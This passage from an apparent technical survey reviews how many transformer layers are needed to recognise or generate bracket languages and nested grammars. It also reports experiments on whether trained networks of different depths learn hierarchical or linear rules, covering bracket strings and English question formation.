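Yao and colleagues' recognising network uses D + 1 layers. In each of the first D layers, every bracket attends to the nearest unmatched bracket on each side. If an opening bracket and the closing bracket to its right have the same type, the network marks both as matched. If their types differ, it records an error. Each of these layers matches the innermost remaining pairs, and the last layer checks that every bracket has a match. In `([])()`, the first layer matches the square pair and the final round pair, and the second layer matches the outer round pair. In `([)]`, the first layer records an error because `[` is next to `)`.

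Attention doesn't have to find a bracket's partner. In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied two-layer networks whose first layer supplies each bracket's type and nesting depth. They argue that adding a matched pair such as `[]` to a valid string doesn't change which bracket may close next, so the pair's contributions to the second layer's attention sum must cancel. Otherwise, enough copies of the pair would outweigh everything else. The contributions can cancel only if the ratio between the weights on the pair's two brackets is the same for every closing bracket that attends to them.

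Uniform attention meets this condition. The sum then contains only the brackets that are still open, and the feedforward step must determine which of them is innermost. This takes much more width. Wen and colleagues' construction uses a feedforward network with six layers and width proportional to k²D². For eight bracket types and a nesting depth of ten, k²D² is 6,400, while log k is 3, ignoring constant factors.

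Trained networks may use either method or something in between. Yao and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Ebrahimi, Gelda and Zhang in which the second layer of a trained two-layer network attended almost entirely to the innermost open bracket. Wen and colleagues trained two-layer networks on many versions of the task and found that this pattern was not typical, even in networks that were at least 97% accurate. Networks that came closer to meeting the cancellation condition generalised better, and penalising violations of it during training improved results on longer strings.

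Hayakawa and Sato (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Hierarchical Language Recognition and Generation by Transformers*, removed both the limit on nesting depth and the position vectors. They add a start token, whose share of attention shrinks as the string gets longer and so indicates the position. Their recognising network has five layers:

- Layer one works out the position from the weight on the start token.
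- Layers two and three compute the nesting depth d and also d + 1, because the nesting depth just after a closing bracket is one less than just after its partner.
- Layer four checks whether the string is still correct at each position. This check is reliable only if everything before that position is correct.
- Layer five confirms that no check has failed and that the nesting depth ends at zero.

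The checks in layer four may be unreliable after the first mistake in a string. The network still catches that mistake, because everything before it is correct, and later results can't change the answer. Three layers are enough for generation, because the network can skip the checks.

| Construction | Language | Task | Layers | Width grows with | Position vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues | Dyck-(k, D) | recognition | D + 1 | log k | i/n |
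| Yao and colleagues | Dyck-(k, D) | generation | 2 | log k | i/n |
| Wen and colleagues | Dyck-(k, D) | generation | 2, the first assumed | k²D² | none |
| Hayakawa and Sato | k types, any nesting depth | recognition | 5 | log k | none |
| Hayakawa and Sato | k types, any nesting depth | generation | 3 | log k | none |

Each row gives an upper bound on the number of layers needed, meaning that some network with that many layers can do the task. A lower bound would show that no network with fewer layers can.

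### Hahn's limit for unbounded length

These constructions seem to conflict with Michael Hahn's *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (2020), which many later papers cite as proof that transformers cannot handle nesting. Yao and colleagues summarise two of its results. With hard attention, which copies one value instead of averaging, no transformer recognises Dyck-1 for strings of every length. With softmax attention, a transformer cannot predict Dyck strings perfectly if its steps can magnify small differences only up to a fixed limit.

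The softmax result holds because changing one bracket in a string of length N typically shifts an average by only about 1/N. If the later steps can magnify this shift by at most a fixed factor, a valid string and an invalid one that differ in one bracket produce nearly the same output when N is large.

Each construction changes one or more of Hahn's assumptions:

- The two-layer algorithm for Dyck-1 averages instead of copying, and its answer depends on whether a number is exactly zero. The gap between accepting and rejecting shrinks as the string grows, so the network can be right at every length without being confident at every length.
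- Yao and colleagues' recognising network retains hard attention but limits the nesting depth to D.
- Their generating network limits the nesting depth and uses layer normalisation, which can magnify a difference by a factor that grows with the length.
- Wen and colleagues also limit the nesting depth, and their normalisation rescales even the smallest vectors to full length.
- Hayakawa and Sato's networks allow any nesting depth but use layer normalisation in every layer.

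Hahn's limit therefore applies to particular kinds of attention and normalisation. It doesn't show that nesting requires more layers as strings get longer. Yao and colleagues' recognising network uses an extra layer for each level of nesting, but it relies on hard attention, which cannot count. Two layers with averaging attention can handle Dyck-1 at any nesting depth.

### One layer for each level of a tree

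Bracket strings are a simple case, because each symbol shows whether it opens or closes something. In a richer grammar, the network has to work out which words form a phrase and what kind of phrase it is. A context-free grammar describes phrases with rules that replace one symbol with several, such as "noun phrase → determiner, noun". Applying the rules from a start symbol down to the words produces a tree.

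In *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars*, Nandakumar, Qu and colleagues (2026) consider grammars whose trees have a fixed number of levels, d. No symbol can contain another copy of itself, so each grammar produces only finitely many sentences. They construct a transformer that reads the beginning of a sentence and predicts which words may come next, with arbitrarily small error. It has d attention layers followed by 5d + 7 feedforward layers.

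The attention layers work upwards through the tree. In the first layer, a head gathers the words that belong to the same phrase, and the feedforward step identifies the phrase by looking up the rule that produces those words. The next layer combines phrases into larger ones in the same way. The remaining feedforward layers then work downwards at the last position, from the unfinished part of the tree to the possible next words.

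This is also an upper bound. Zhao and colleagues showed in 2023 that transformers can parse context-free grammars, but their number of layers grew with sentence length, which can be exponential in the number of levels. Converting the grammar into a finite-state machine can also make the number of states grow exponentially with d.

The construction needs few layers but many heads. Its attention weights depend only on position, so the phrase boundaries must be fixed in advance for each head. Every layer therefore needs one head for each possible tree shape. If each node may have two or three children, there are 12 shapes with two levels of branching, 1,872 with three and over six billion with four. Nandakumar and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is not tight for a real collection of parsed sentences such as the Penn Treebank.

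Their result also doesn't show that d attention layers are necessary. The sentences have a maximum length, so a single attention layer could pass all the words to one enormous feedforward step. The extra layers let the network build phrases out of smaller phrases without storing every sentence separately.

### Layers that grow with the logarithm of the length

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) show in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* that a transformer can recognise any regular language, meaning any language that a machine with a fixed number of states can check, using a number of layers proportional to log n, where n is the length of the string. Every Dyck-(k, D) is regular, so a transformer can recognise it without processing the string from left to right or one level at a time.

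The logarithm arises because the machine's steps can be combined in any grouping. Each symbol corresponds to a table that gives the next state for every current state. Two neighbouring tables combine into one table for a pair of symbols, two of those combine into a table for four symbols, and so on, so a string of length n takes about log n rounds of combining.

Merrill and Sabharwal give two versions. One repeats a block of eight layers log n times, rounded up, and adds nine other layers, so the same weights work at every string length. The other has different weights in each layer and needs 4 log n + 5 layers, again rounding the logarithm up. By this formula, a 32-layer network can handle strings of up to 64 symbols. (The paper's introduction gives 107 because it leaves out the rounding.) They also construct a network that determines whether two points in a graph are connected. Each round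 doubles the length of the paths checked, so the number of layers again grows with the logarithm of the graph's size.

These are upper bounds. The matching claim that no fixed number of layers is enough for all regular languages relies on an unproven but widely believed conjecture in complexity theory, and it concerns the hardest regular languages. Dyck-(k, D) is easier, since Yao and colleagues generate it with two layers. For general context-free languages, Merrill and Sabharwal cite a classical result that circuits of logarithmic depth can recognise them, and leave the number of transformer layers to future work.

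Their experiments used one of the hardest regular languages. The input is a sequence of rearrangements of five objects, and at every position the network has to give the combined effect of all the rearrangements so far. Merrill and Sabharwal trained networks with 6 to 24 layers on 100 million sequences of up to 1,024 symbols, then measured how far into a sequence each network stayed at least 95% accurate. For the best run at each number of layers, the results were close to

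layers = 4.8 log n − 15.8

According to this fit, six layers reach about 23 symbols and 24 layers about 310. Doubling the length takes nearly five more layers. Increasing the width helped far less. In six-layer networks with widths from 128 to 1,024, each doubling added only about seven symbols. Using the best run shows what training can achieve rather than what it usually achieves, but it makes the results easier to compare with the theory.

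### A lower bound for layers that count

Yang and colleagues prove, without relying on any conjecture, that for every k there is a language that a transformer with k layers can recognise but one with k − 1 layers cannot. They prove this for the masked, limited-precision model described above, and also for several common position encodings. The theorem assumes one set of weights for inputs of every length, so a shallower network might still recognise the language up to some maximum length.

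The languages that separate the layers contain strings of alternating blocks. Strings in L₃ have a block of a's, then b's, then a's again, such as `aabbba`. L₄ adds a block of b's, and so on. The blocks can have any length, so the network has to track the order of the changes without relying on the number of symbols.

The proof removes one level of counting at a time. Yang and colleagues treat a string as a path on a grid that moves one step in one direction for each a and in the other for each b. Each innermost comparison in a formula, such as "twice the number of a's is at most three times the number of b's", divides the grid along a straight line. A large enough grid contains a rectangle that none of these lines crosses. While the path stays inside this rectangle, the comparisons give the same answers, so the proof can replace them with constants. Repeating this leaves a formula with only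 one level of counting, which is largely insensitive to the order of the symbols. But the order still matters in the language that remains, which is a contradiction.

Yang and colleagues summarise the result by saying that k layers can recognise Lₖ₊₂ but not Lₖ₊₃. These numbers apply to predicting the next symbol in a string that is valid so far, but accepting or rejecting arbitrary strings takes more layers. For example, one level of counting cannot distinguish `aabb` from `abab`, although only the first belongs to L₂. The paper's general construction uses k layers to recognise Lₖ.

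The trained networks, which had no position vectors, largely followed the prediction. On L₅, accuracy on longer strings was 11% with one layer, 51% with two and 100% with three. On L₈, it rose from 52% with four layers to 95% with six. In theory, ten layers are enough for L₁₂, but the ten-layer network reached only 62%, so something other than the number of layers also limited learning.

None of these languages contains nesting. In the same model, two layers recognise Dyck-1 at every nesting depth, while each additional pair of blocks in Lₖ requires more layers. Tracking more changes in order therefore places a different demand on the network than tracking more open brackets.

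Yang and colleagues also describe a theorem of Chen et al. (2025) that allows the network to change with its input length. To compose k + 1 functions, a network with k layers needs a width that grows as a power of the length, while a network with one more layer can be far narrower. Much like the communication bound for one layer, the theorem gives a lower bound on layers only for networks of limited width.

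### Trained networks on tree-generated data

Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models*, compared the layers of trained transformers with the steps of belief propagation, an exact algorithm that passes probabilities along the branches of a tree. They generated sentences from random grammars whose trees have L levels, and trained the transformers to predict the next word. Belief propagation gives the best possible prediction. It takes L − 1 steps up from the words already seen to the hidden symbols above them, then L steps down to the next word, or 2L − 1 in total.

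Most of the experiments used four-level trees, for which the algorithm has seven steps, and transformers with eight layers. Doshi and colleagues used linear regression to predict the contents of each step from each layer of a trained network. The regressions predicted early steps best from early layers and later steps best from later layers, which is good evidence that the networks approximate the algorithm in order.

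The researchers also trained each network on two artificial languages that shared the upper levels of the tree but had different words and lower-level rules. Sentences with the same meaning produced the most similar vectors in the middle layers, where the algorithm reaches the shared symbols. In deeper networks, the similarity still peaked near the middle, because the networks had spread the same computation over all their layers instead of finishing it early.

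Doshi and colleagues add that a network with too few layers for the computation would predict less well. The number of steps makes this plausible but doesn't prove that the network needs at least 2L − 1 layers. If every tree has the same shape, the downward steps can be merged into one, which reduces the total from 2L − 1 steps to L + 1, or from seven to five for four levels. The trained networks resembled one version or the other, depending on the amount of training data and on how often sentences mixed the two languages.

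Networks with enough layers did not always learn the whole tree. With little training data, the eight-layer networks learned only the rules nearest the words. As the data increased, their error fell in steps, and each step matched the error that belief propagation would achieve with one more level of rules.

### Nesting deeper than in training

The constructions imply different results for strings nested more deeply than any in training. A network that counts the way the two-layer algorithm does should handle them without extra layers if its numbers are precise enough. A network that clears one level of brackets per layer should fail. For example, Yao and colleagues' recognising network for a nesting depth of two has three layers. Given `((()))`, it would match the two inner pairs, leave the outer pair unmatched and reject a valid string.

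Yao and colleagues found that two-layer networks can learn quite deep nesting when training includes it. They trained separate networks on languages with maximum nesting depths of 3, 5, 10 and 15 and up to 128 types of bracket. Accuracy on closing brackets was above 99.9% on strings as long as those in training and above 94% on strings up to twice as long. They also varied the number of layers from one to ten, using a language with eight types of bracket and a maximum nesting depth of ten. Networks with two or more layers were nearly perfect at the lengths seen in training. On longer strings, only the networks that encoded each position i as a single number proportional to i remained nearly perfect, while those that used sine and cosine waves or learned position vectors did much worse.

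The longer test strings had the same maximum nesting depth as the training strings, so these results concern length. Yao and colleagues suspect that their way of encoding nesting depth would be hard to learn and extend beyond a fixed limit. One reason is that the formula gives neighboring depths closer scores as depth increases. For D = 10, an opening bracket at the correct depth of 10 scores about 11 points more than one at depth 11, before the position term is added. If the network applied the same formula beyond its limit, the difference between depths 20 and 21 would be only 0.6. The position term can add as much as one point, so a more recent bracket at the wrong depth could outscore the correct one.

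A looped, or depth-recurrent, transformer could avoid a fixed limit on nesting depth because it applies the same block of layers repeatedly and can vary the number of repetitions with the input. The first D layers of Yao and colleagues' recognising network are identical, so a looped network could store one of them and repeat it as often as the nesting requires. The string `((()))` would then need three repetitions and the final check, with no new weights.

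The looped network of Merrill and Sabharwal sets the number of repetitions by the length of the string instead. This is far more efficient for long strings with many levels, but their theorem applies only to a language fixed in advance. Raising the maximum nesting depth of Dyck-(k, D) produces a new language whose machine has more states. With two types of bracket, the number of possible stacks rises from 7 at a nesting depth of two to 2,047 at a nesting depth of ten. The theorem therefore doesn't provide a single looped network that works for every nesting depth.

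Merrill and Sabharwal's experiments support the logarithmic relation between layers and length, but their networks had different weights in every layer, so the experiments do not test whether a looped network would learn a repeatable procedure. A direct test would train a looped network on shallow nesting, then test it on deeper strings with more repetitions.

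## Which bracket rule models of one, two and three layers learn

Li and colleagues trained 270 transformers, 90 each with one, two and three layers, on bracket strings that fit both NESTED and EQUAL-COUNT. Even the one-layer networks could very probably represent NESTED at these lengths, so the results mainly concern which rule training selects. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024) first described the networks and released their weights in *Twin Studies of Factors in OOD Generalization*, and the later paper examined their attention patterns.

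### How the 270 networks differed

Every network had a width of 64. The researchers varied the number of layers, the number of heads (two settings) and the strength of weight decay, a penalty that shrinks the weights during training (0, 0.001 or 0.01). For each combination they trained 15 networks, pairing each of five random initialisations with each of three data orders. All 270 networks reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the kind seen in training.

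Each string had a random even length from 2 to 40, with most lengths near the middle of that range. The researchers drew the strings that the network should accept at random from all nested strings of the chosen length. To make the strings it should reject, they picked opening or closing brackets with equal probability and discarded any string with the same number of each. They also discarded duplicates, which left few short strings to accept, since only 2,055 nested strings have 16 or fewer brackets. They trained each network for five passes over a set of 200,000 different strings.

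Every network must compare the counts to reach 99% accuracy on these data. Among coin-toss strings of 22 brackets with unequal counts, about 37% have 12 brackets of one kind and 10 of the other, the smallest possible difference, so a rough comparison would not be enough. Checking only for closing brackets that come too early would also fall short, because about 19% of these strings have none and fail only because some brackets remain open at the end. The data do not determine whether a network also checks the order of the brackets when the counts are equal.

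### Results by number of layers

| | One layer | Two layers | Three layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks trained | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Parameters in each | 53,000 | 103,000 | 153,000 |
| 0% OOD accuracy (EQUAL-COUNT) | 61 | 0 | 5 |
| About 55%, by FIRST-SYMBOL | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% or more (close to NESTED) | 0 | 15 | 13 |
| Other results | 11 | 75 | 72 |

The largest difference is between one layer and two. Of the 66 networks that accepted every held-out string, 61 had one layer and none had two. The 11 one-layer networks in the last row also leaned towards EQUAL-COUNT but did not follow it perfectly. Only 2% of the two-layer networks scored below 20%.

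In this experiment, two-layer networks learned the hierarchical rule more reliably than networks with one or three layers. The three-layer networks varied the most. Their most common result was close to EQUAL-COUNT, with 20 of the 90 scoring below 10%, but almost as many three-layer as two-layer networks reached 90%.

In 90 runs by Li and colleagues, no one-layer network learned NESTED, so that rule is a rare outcome for one-layer networks under these training conditions. The failures do not prove that such networks cannot learn it. If each run had a 3% chance of learning NESTED, all 90 would still fail about 6% of the time. A different width, data set or length of training could also change how often one-layer networks learn the rule.

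Each extra layer also added about 50,000 parameters, so a three-layer network had nearly three times as many as a one-layer network. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of performing attention more than once from the effect of having more parameters.

### The range between the two rules

More than half of the networks are in the last row of the table. Most of these rejected some of the held-out strings and accepted others, so they followed neither rule consistently.

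The training data allow this because they contain no strings with equal counts that are not nested. A network can compare the counts and then reject any subset of such strings without making a mistake in training. NESTED rejects all of them and EQUAL-COUNT rejects none, so the two rules are the ends of a range.

FIRST-SYMBOL falls within this range. Li and colleagues point out that the 18 networks must also have been using something else on familiar strings, because the first symbol alone cannot explain their in-distribution accuracy of at least 99%. The simplest possibility is that they accepted a string if its counts were equal and it began with an opening bracket. This rule makes no mistakes on the training data, and it gives the same answers as FIRST-SYMBOL on the held-out strings, where the counts are always equal.

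If these networks learned to test for a closing bracket at the start of a string, they had learned part of NESTED. Such a bracket is the earliest possible violation of nesting. The hand-built one-layer network for NESTED also tests for it at position 1, then tests later positions in the same way. The 18 trained networks behaved as if they made only the first test. Their answers were nearly identical string by string, so they are unlikely to have reached 55% by guessing.

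A few such tests are enough to reject most strings that are not correctly nested. There are 646,646 such strings with 22 brackets and equal counts, and 125,970 of them begin with an opening bracket and end with a closing one. A network that compared the counts and checked just the first and last symbols would reject about 80% of the 646,646 strings without computing the nesting depth anywhere in the middle.

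This makes high scores harder to interpret. Li and colleagues count a network as having settled on NESTED if its OOD accuracy stays at 80% or above, but a network could come close to that by checking the two ends of each string. Scores above 90% are better evidence. Only three of the 270 networks rejected every held-out string, and even a perfect score does not establish that a network tracks nesting. The attention patterns provide some independent evidence that it does.

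### Heads, seeds and recurrent networks

Changing the number of heads made no significant difference to OOD accuracy at any number of layers. Li and colleagues present this as a test of width and relate it to other findings that width has little effect on generalisation. However, the heads shared a fixed total width of 64, so adding heads made each one narrower and left the number of parameters unchanged. The result suggests that splitting that width among more heads does not help, but it does not show how a one-layer network with vectors of 256 or 1,024 numbers would perform.

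The seed mattered much more. The researchers compared networks that differed only in their initial weights, then networks that differed only in the order of the training data. Either change could move OOD accuracy by more than 90 percentage points, although most differences were far smaller. The two changes affected OOD accuracy about equally, and neither noticeably affected in-distribution accuracy.

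The split among three-layer networks also appeared in a later, larger set of runs, so it is not an accident of the few seeds in the first study. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) trained 100 new three-layer networks on the original data, using ten initialisations and ten data orders. Most learned something close to EQUAL-COUNT, a smaller group came close to NESTED, and the average OOD accuracy was 31%. Changing the mix of training strings shifted these proportions, even though the new mix still fitted both rules.

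Li and colleagues also trained LSTMs, recurrent networks with learned gates that control what the stored vector keeps from one symbol to the next. The 2024 paper describes them as consistently learning the hierarchical rule. Every LSTM scored above 60% on the held-out strings, which rules out EQUAL-COUNT, the rule that only compares the final counts. A score of 60% would not be enough to show that a network had learned the hierarchical rule.

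One plausible reason is that an LSTM processes the brackets in order. If it adds one for each opening bracket and subtracts one for each closing bracket, it has the nesting depth at every position. To follow NESTED, it then only has to store whether the depth ever fell below zero. A one-layer transformer can get the final difference between opening and closing brackets from a single average, without computing the earlier differences. But the LSTMs also had about 250,000 parameters, more than any of the transformers, so architecture was not the only difference in this comparison either.

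### The order in which rules appear

At the start of training, most networks rejected nearly all held-out strings, which gave them high OOD accuracy before they had learned either rule. Li and colleagues suggest this happens because the rejected training strings are much more varied than the accepted ones, so an unfamiliar string resembles them more. A high score early in training therefore doesn't show that a network has learned NESTED, so the researchers looked for scores that stayed high until the end.

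Most one-layer networks then appeared to go through a FIRST-SYMBOL phase. The evidence is partly indirect, because the researchers saved the full weights at only five points in training and had only accuracy scores in between. At the saved points, they could check a network's answers string by string, and one-layer networks with OOD accuracy between 54% and 56% almost always followed the first symbol. Two- and three-layer networks passed through the same accuracy range, but string-by-string checks showed that they were not using FIRST-SYMBOL.

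Relying on the first symbol helps the network early in training, before it can compare counts precisely. Once it can compare them accurately, the first symbol adds nothing, because every training string with equal counts begins with an opening bracket. Li and colleagues describe the remaining dependence on the first symbol as a vestigial circuit, meaning one that helped earlier in training but that the finished network no longer needs for familiar strings.

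Models often settled on EQUAL-COUNT at the same time as their in-distribution accuracy stabilised, while NESTED tended to appear much later. Murty and colleagues used the term "structural grokking" for hierarchical generalisation that appears well after in-distribution performance has levelled off. The delay makes sense if a network first learns to compare counts, which it needs to fit the training data, and later learns to check order, which the training data don't require.

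The length of training also matters. Each network was trained on one million strings, counting repeats, and every network had reached stable in-distribution accuracy after 900,000. On the held-out strings, however, only 53% of the networks had settled at 20% or lower or at 80% or higher by 975,000 strings. The others were still changing or had settled in between. Some of the two- and three-layer networks might well have moved closer to NESTED with more training.

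It is less clear whether longer training would change the rule that one-layer networks learn. Those with weight decay had all converged to EQUAL-COUNT, where they made almost no errors that could push them towards another rule. But the networks that Murty and colleagues trained on English had also stopped making errors on familiar data long before they changed rules. Li and colleagues did not extend the one-layer runs to test this.

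### Weight decay acts differently at each number of layers

With weight decay, every one-layer network learned EQUAL-COUNT. Without it, 18 of 30 followed FIRST-SYMBOL on the held-out strings and the other 12 leaned towards EQUAL-COUNT. This fits the idea of a vestigial circuit, because weight decay keeps shrinking weights, and nothing counteracts the shrinkage once a circuit no longer reduces the training error.

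Removing that circuit made the one-layer networks worse at checking nesting, because FIRST-SYMBOL at least rejects the held-out strings that begin with a closing bracket. So removing unnecessary circuits does not necessarily make a network more hierarchical.

Weight decay had the opposite effect on OOD accuracy in two-layer networks. They tended to favour NESTED without it, and did so more reliably with it. At the strongest weight decay, Li and colleagues classify all 30 networks as learning NESTED. The direction of the effect is clear, but that label is generous, since only 15 of the 90 two-layer networks scored 90% or more.

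At three layers, weight decay again favoured EQUAL-COUNT, although individual runs still varied widely. The differences between networks trained with and without weight decay were statistically significant at every depth.

So weight decay does not inherently favour hierarchical or linear rules. If it favoured the rule that is easier to describe in words, it should have pushed all three groups towards the same rule. Weight decay penalises large weights, and the size of the weights a network needs to carry out a rule may depend on how many layers it can use. The experiment shows the reversal but does not measure how large the weights for each rule would have to be.

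### Heads that track violations

Li and colleagues also examined the attention from the end marker to each bracket. They call a position with negative nesting depth a violation.

They found two kinds of head that separate violations from other positions:

- A violation-detecting head gives more attention to the violations.
- A sign-matching head favours violations if the last bracket is itself a violation, and favours the other positions if it is not.

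Both types occurred in two- and three-layer networks, but never in a first layer, where attention weights cannot depend on nesting depth.

These heads were good predictors of the rule a network would follow. Li and colleagues identified them using only familiar strings, then predicted that any network with at least one would score above 50% on the held-out strings. Among the 180 two- and three-layer networks, 96% of those with such a head did score above 50% (a precision of 0.96). However, 32% of the networks that scored above 50% had no such head (a recall of 0.68).

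The missing 32% are not surprising, since the two-layer algorithm for Dyck-1 and the construction of Wen and colleagues both work with uniform attention. A head that concentrates on violations can still help by strengthening a weak signal. If one violation occurs among 22 brackets, uniform attention reduces its contribution to about a twentieth, while a head that attends mainly to that position passes on nearly all of it.

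The number of layers and the weight decay were also predictive on their own. In another test, Li and colleagues randomly split the 270 networks into 150 for fitting a predictor and 120 for testing it, and repeated this 50 times. They measured how often the predictor ranked a network close to NESTED above one that was not, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A predictor based on the presence of a hierarchical head scored 0.85, while one based only on the number of layers, the number of heads and the weight decay scored 0.95.

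That second predictor had seen other networks trained under the same conditions. When the researchers held out all 30 networks with a given number of layers and weight decay for testing, its score fell to 0.54, while the predictor based on attention heads still scored 0.73. Training conditions therefore predict the rule well when other networks have already been trained in that setting, while attention patterns provide some information about a new one. Among networks trained under the same conditions, those with hierarchical heads generally scored higher, so the heads also account for some of the variation between seeds.

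### When the heads help and when they interfere

A head can predict a rule without being part of the mechanism that carries it out. To test this, Li and colleagues replaced the attention weights in every head of a trained network with equal weights over all the tokens it could attend to, and left the rest of the network unchanged.

On familiar strings, this lowered accuracy by only 0.5% on average. But familiar strings are a poor test of whether the attention patterns matter, because comparing the counts is enough to classify all of them, and that comparison needs equal attention. A network could lose its check for violations completely and still answer correctly. Li and colleagues propose more generally that trained networks contain backup circuits that compensate for damage on familiar data but become unreliable on other data.

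The effects on held-out strings were much larger. Networks with violation-detecting heads usually became less accurate, as they should if those heads help to find misplaced brackets, whereas networks with sign-matching heads usually became more accurate. The sign-matching heads were interfering with hierarchical generalisation, even though they were associated with it.

The definition of a sign-matching head suggests how this could happen. Every held-out string has equal counts, so its nesting depth ends at zero and its last bracket is never a violation. A sign-matching head will therefore favour the positions that are not violations and give less weight to the evidence for rejecting the string. Replacing its pattern with equal weights restores some of that evidence. Li and colleagues did not test this account. They suggest that the heads are either side effects of learning NESTED or components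 that malfunction on unfamiliar strings. They reject the idea that they are leftovers like the FIRST-SYMBOL circuit, because weight decay makes the heads more common.

Replacing the attention in one head at a time had the same kinds of effect, though usually smaller ones, and so did replacing each pattern with its average over the held-out data. The reversal appeared when the researchers classified heads by whether they showed the sign-matching pattern on the held-out strings. When they classified heads by their behaviour on familiar strings instead, removing either type tended to lower OOD accuracy. Li and colleagues found no such reversal in their networks for English questions, so it is not general.

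Attention can matter far more in a different bracket task. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer networks with one head per layer to predict the next symbol in strings with 20 to 40 types of bracket. They blocked the second layer's attention from a closing bracket to its matching opening bracket. On the harder versions of the task, this lowered accuracy for pairs at least ten positions apart by 97 percentage points, compared with about one point when they blocked a randomly chosen connection.

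The role that Li and colleagues found for attention may be specific to classifying strings with one type of bracket, where the network does not have to retrieve a bracket's type and a violation anywhere is enough to reject the string. When there are 40 types, the network has to retrieve the type of one particular opening bracket, which is hard to recover from an equal average over the string.

Sharma and colleagues could also estimate the nesting depth fairly well from the vectors in the second layer, yet removing the directions that encoded it made no difference to accuracy on the harder tasks. Other interventions suggested that attention had already used some of this information to find the matching bracket. Removing it after that point would not affect accuracy, even if the network had relied on it earlier.

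## Hierarchical generalization in English sentence tasks, by depth

The bracket experiments used networks with at most three layers. On English sentences, researchers have trained networks with up to sixteen layers, with conflicting results. The first studies concluded that transformers learn linear rules from ambiguous examples. A later study found that they often learn hierarchical rules if trained for long enough, and that networks of intermediate depth do so most often.

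### Questions and verb forms

Most of the evidence comes from two tasks that McCoy and colleagues designed. In the first, question formation, the linear rule moves the first auxiliary to the front, while the hierarchical rule moves the main clause's auxiliary.

The second is tense reinflection, where the network rewrites a past-tense sentence in the present. Most English past-tense verbs have the same form for singular and plural subjects, so the network must choose between "sleeps" and "sleep". The verb agrees with its subject under the hierarchical rule and with the most recent noun under the linear rule.

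| Task | Input | Linear rule | Hierarchical rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question formation | The dog that hasn't barked has eaten. | Hasn't the dog that barked has eaten? | Has the dog that hasn't barked eaten? |
| Tense reinflection | The boy near the cars slept. | The boy near the cars sleep. | The boy near the cars sleeps. |

Training leaves out sentence pairs like these, so in the present-tense examples the most recent noun always has the same number as the subject.

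Ahuja and colleagues point out a weakness in the tense task. The subject of the main verb is always the first noun in the sentence, so a network can get every held-out sentence right by making the verb agree with the first noun, without using any nested structure. Question formation is less vulnerable to this problem. Moving the last auxiliary would give the right answer in the table, but it fails on training questions whose object has a relative clause.

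### Two findings of linear generalisation

In *Transformers Generalize Linearly*, Petty and Frank (2021) trained transformers with the original encoder-decoder design, in which the encoder reads the input sentence and the decoder attends to the encoder's results as it writes the output. The networks had three layers, four attention heads and a width of 128. Training could last up to 100 passes over the data but ended early once performance on familiar sentences stopped improving.

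On held-out questions, the transformers had a median accuracy of 0.03% over ten runs, with almost no variation between seeds. The best type of recurrent network reached a median of 32.9%. The transformers also followed the linear rule in tense reinflection and two other tasks. When negating a sentence, they put "not" in the first clause even when that clause was subordinate. In sentences such as "The boy by the king sees himself", they usually took "himself" to refer to the king.

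Petty and Frank concluded that transformers succeed on grammar tests because of huge training sets, not because of a helpful bias in the architecture. They also described the preference for linear rules as consistent with theoretical work on what transformers can't compute, including Hahn's. That connection is weak, because Hahn's limits apply as inputs grow longer, and these sentences are short.

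In *Coloring the Blank Slate*, Mueller, Frank and colleagues (2022) confirmed the result with smaller networks and then asked whether more layers would change it. Their small transformers moved the main auxiliary in only 7% of held-out English questions, averaged over ten runs. In nearly all the others, they moved the first auxiliary, so they had learned the linear rule.

These small "one-layer" models each had one encoder layer and one decoder layer, so they are not one-layer transformers in the sense used for the bracket experiments. A decoder layer of this design contains two attention steps, one over the output so far and one over the encoder's results. Because information could pass through several attention steps in succession, the 7% figure is weak evidence about what a single attention step would learn from English.

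Mueller and colleagues also trained four twelve-layer models (T5, BART and their multilingual versions) that other groups had pre-trained on large amounts of text. After further training on the same ambiguous questions, three of the four moved the main auxiliary in 87% to 99% of held-out questions, and the fourth, multilingual BART, in 59%. Twelve-layer networks of this kind can therefore represent the hierarchical rule.

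To find out whether the depth or the pre-training was responsible, the researchers replaced the pre-trained weights with random ones and trained the networks on the task alone, for up to 500 passes. The networks' best scores on English questions at any point in training were between 40% and 50%, so depth alone was not enough. But they did not settle on the linear rule either, and Mueller and colleagues suggest that networks this large would need far more examples to learn any stable rule.

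To check whether the pre-training text contained examples of the hierarchical rule, the researchers searched 118 million English sentences from multilingual T5's training text for a statement followed by the matching question. They found 13 such pairs with two auxiliaries, and the linear rule fitted all of them. They estimate that, in all of its training, the model may have seen about two pairs that required the hierarchical rule.

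### Longer training

Murty and colleagues challenged the linear finding with a different kind of network and a longer schedule. Theirs were language models, which have no separate encoder and learn to predict every token of the statement and the question in turn. They trained networks with 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 layers for 300,000 steps, with ten seeds at each depth. (A step is one update of the weights, based on a small batch of examples.)

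The networks handled familiar sentences perfectly early on, but many began to follow the hierarchical rule only much later. This delayed change, called structural grokking, also appeared in some of the bracket networks. In ordinary grokking, a network memorises its training examples and only much later answers new examples of the same kind correctly. In structural grokking, the network can already answer those new examples, but late in training it changes how it treats sentences for which the rules give different answers.

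In a replication, Ahuja and colleagues trained six-layer language models on question formation, also for 300,000 steps, or 24 passes over the data. OOD accuracy was 5% after 9,000 steps, and a network saved at 15,000 steps scored 30%. By the end of training, the average over five seeds was 76%. Had they stopped during the first few passes, they would have reached the same conclusion as the earlier studies, that transformers generalise linearly.

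The same experiments suggest that the delay includes more than the time needed to build a hierarchical mechanism. Ahuja and colleagues took the network from step 15,000 and switched off some of its attention heads without changing any other weights. With one selection of heads, it scored 100% on the held-out questions, and with another it scored 0% but still answered familiar questions perfectly. Both rules were therefore available in the same network, and later training changed how much each influenced its answers. The search for the first selection used 100 held-out examples and could in principle have picked up the hierarchical rule from them, but the same search found no such selection in networks with random weights.

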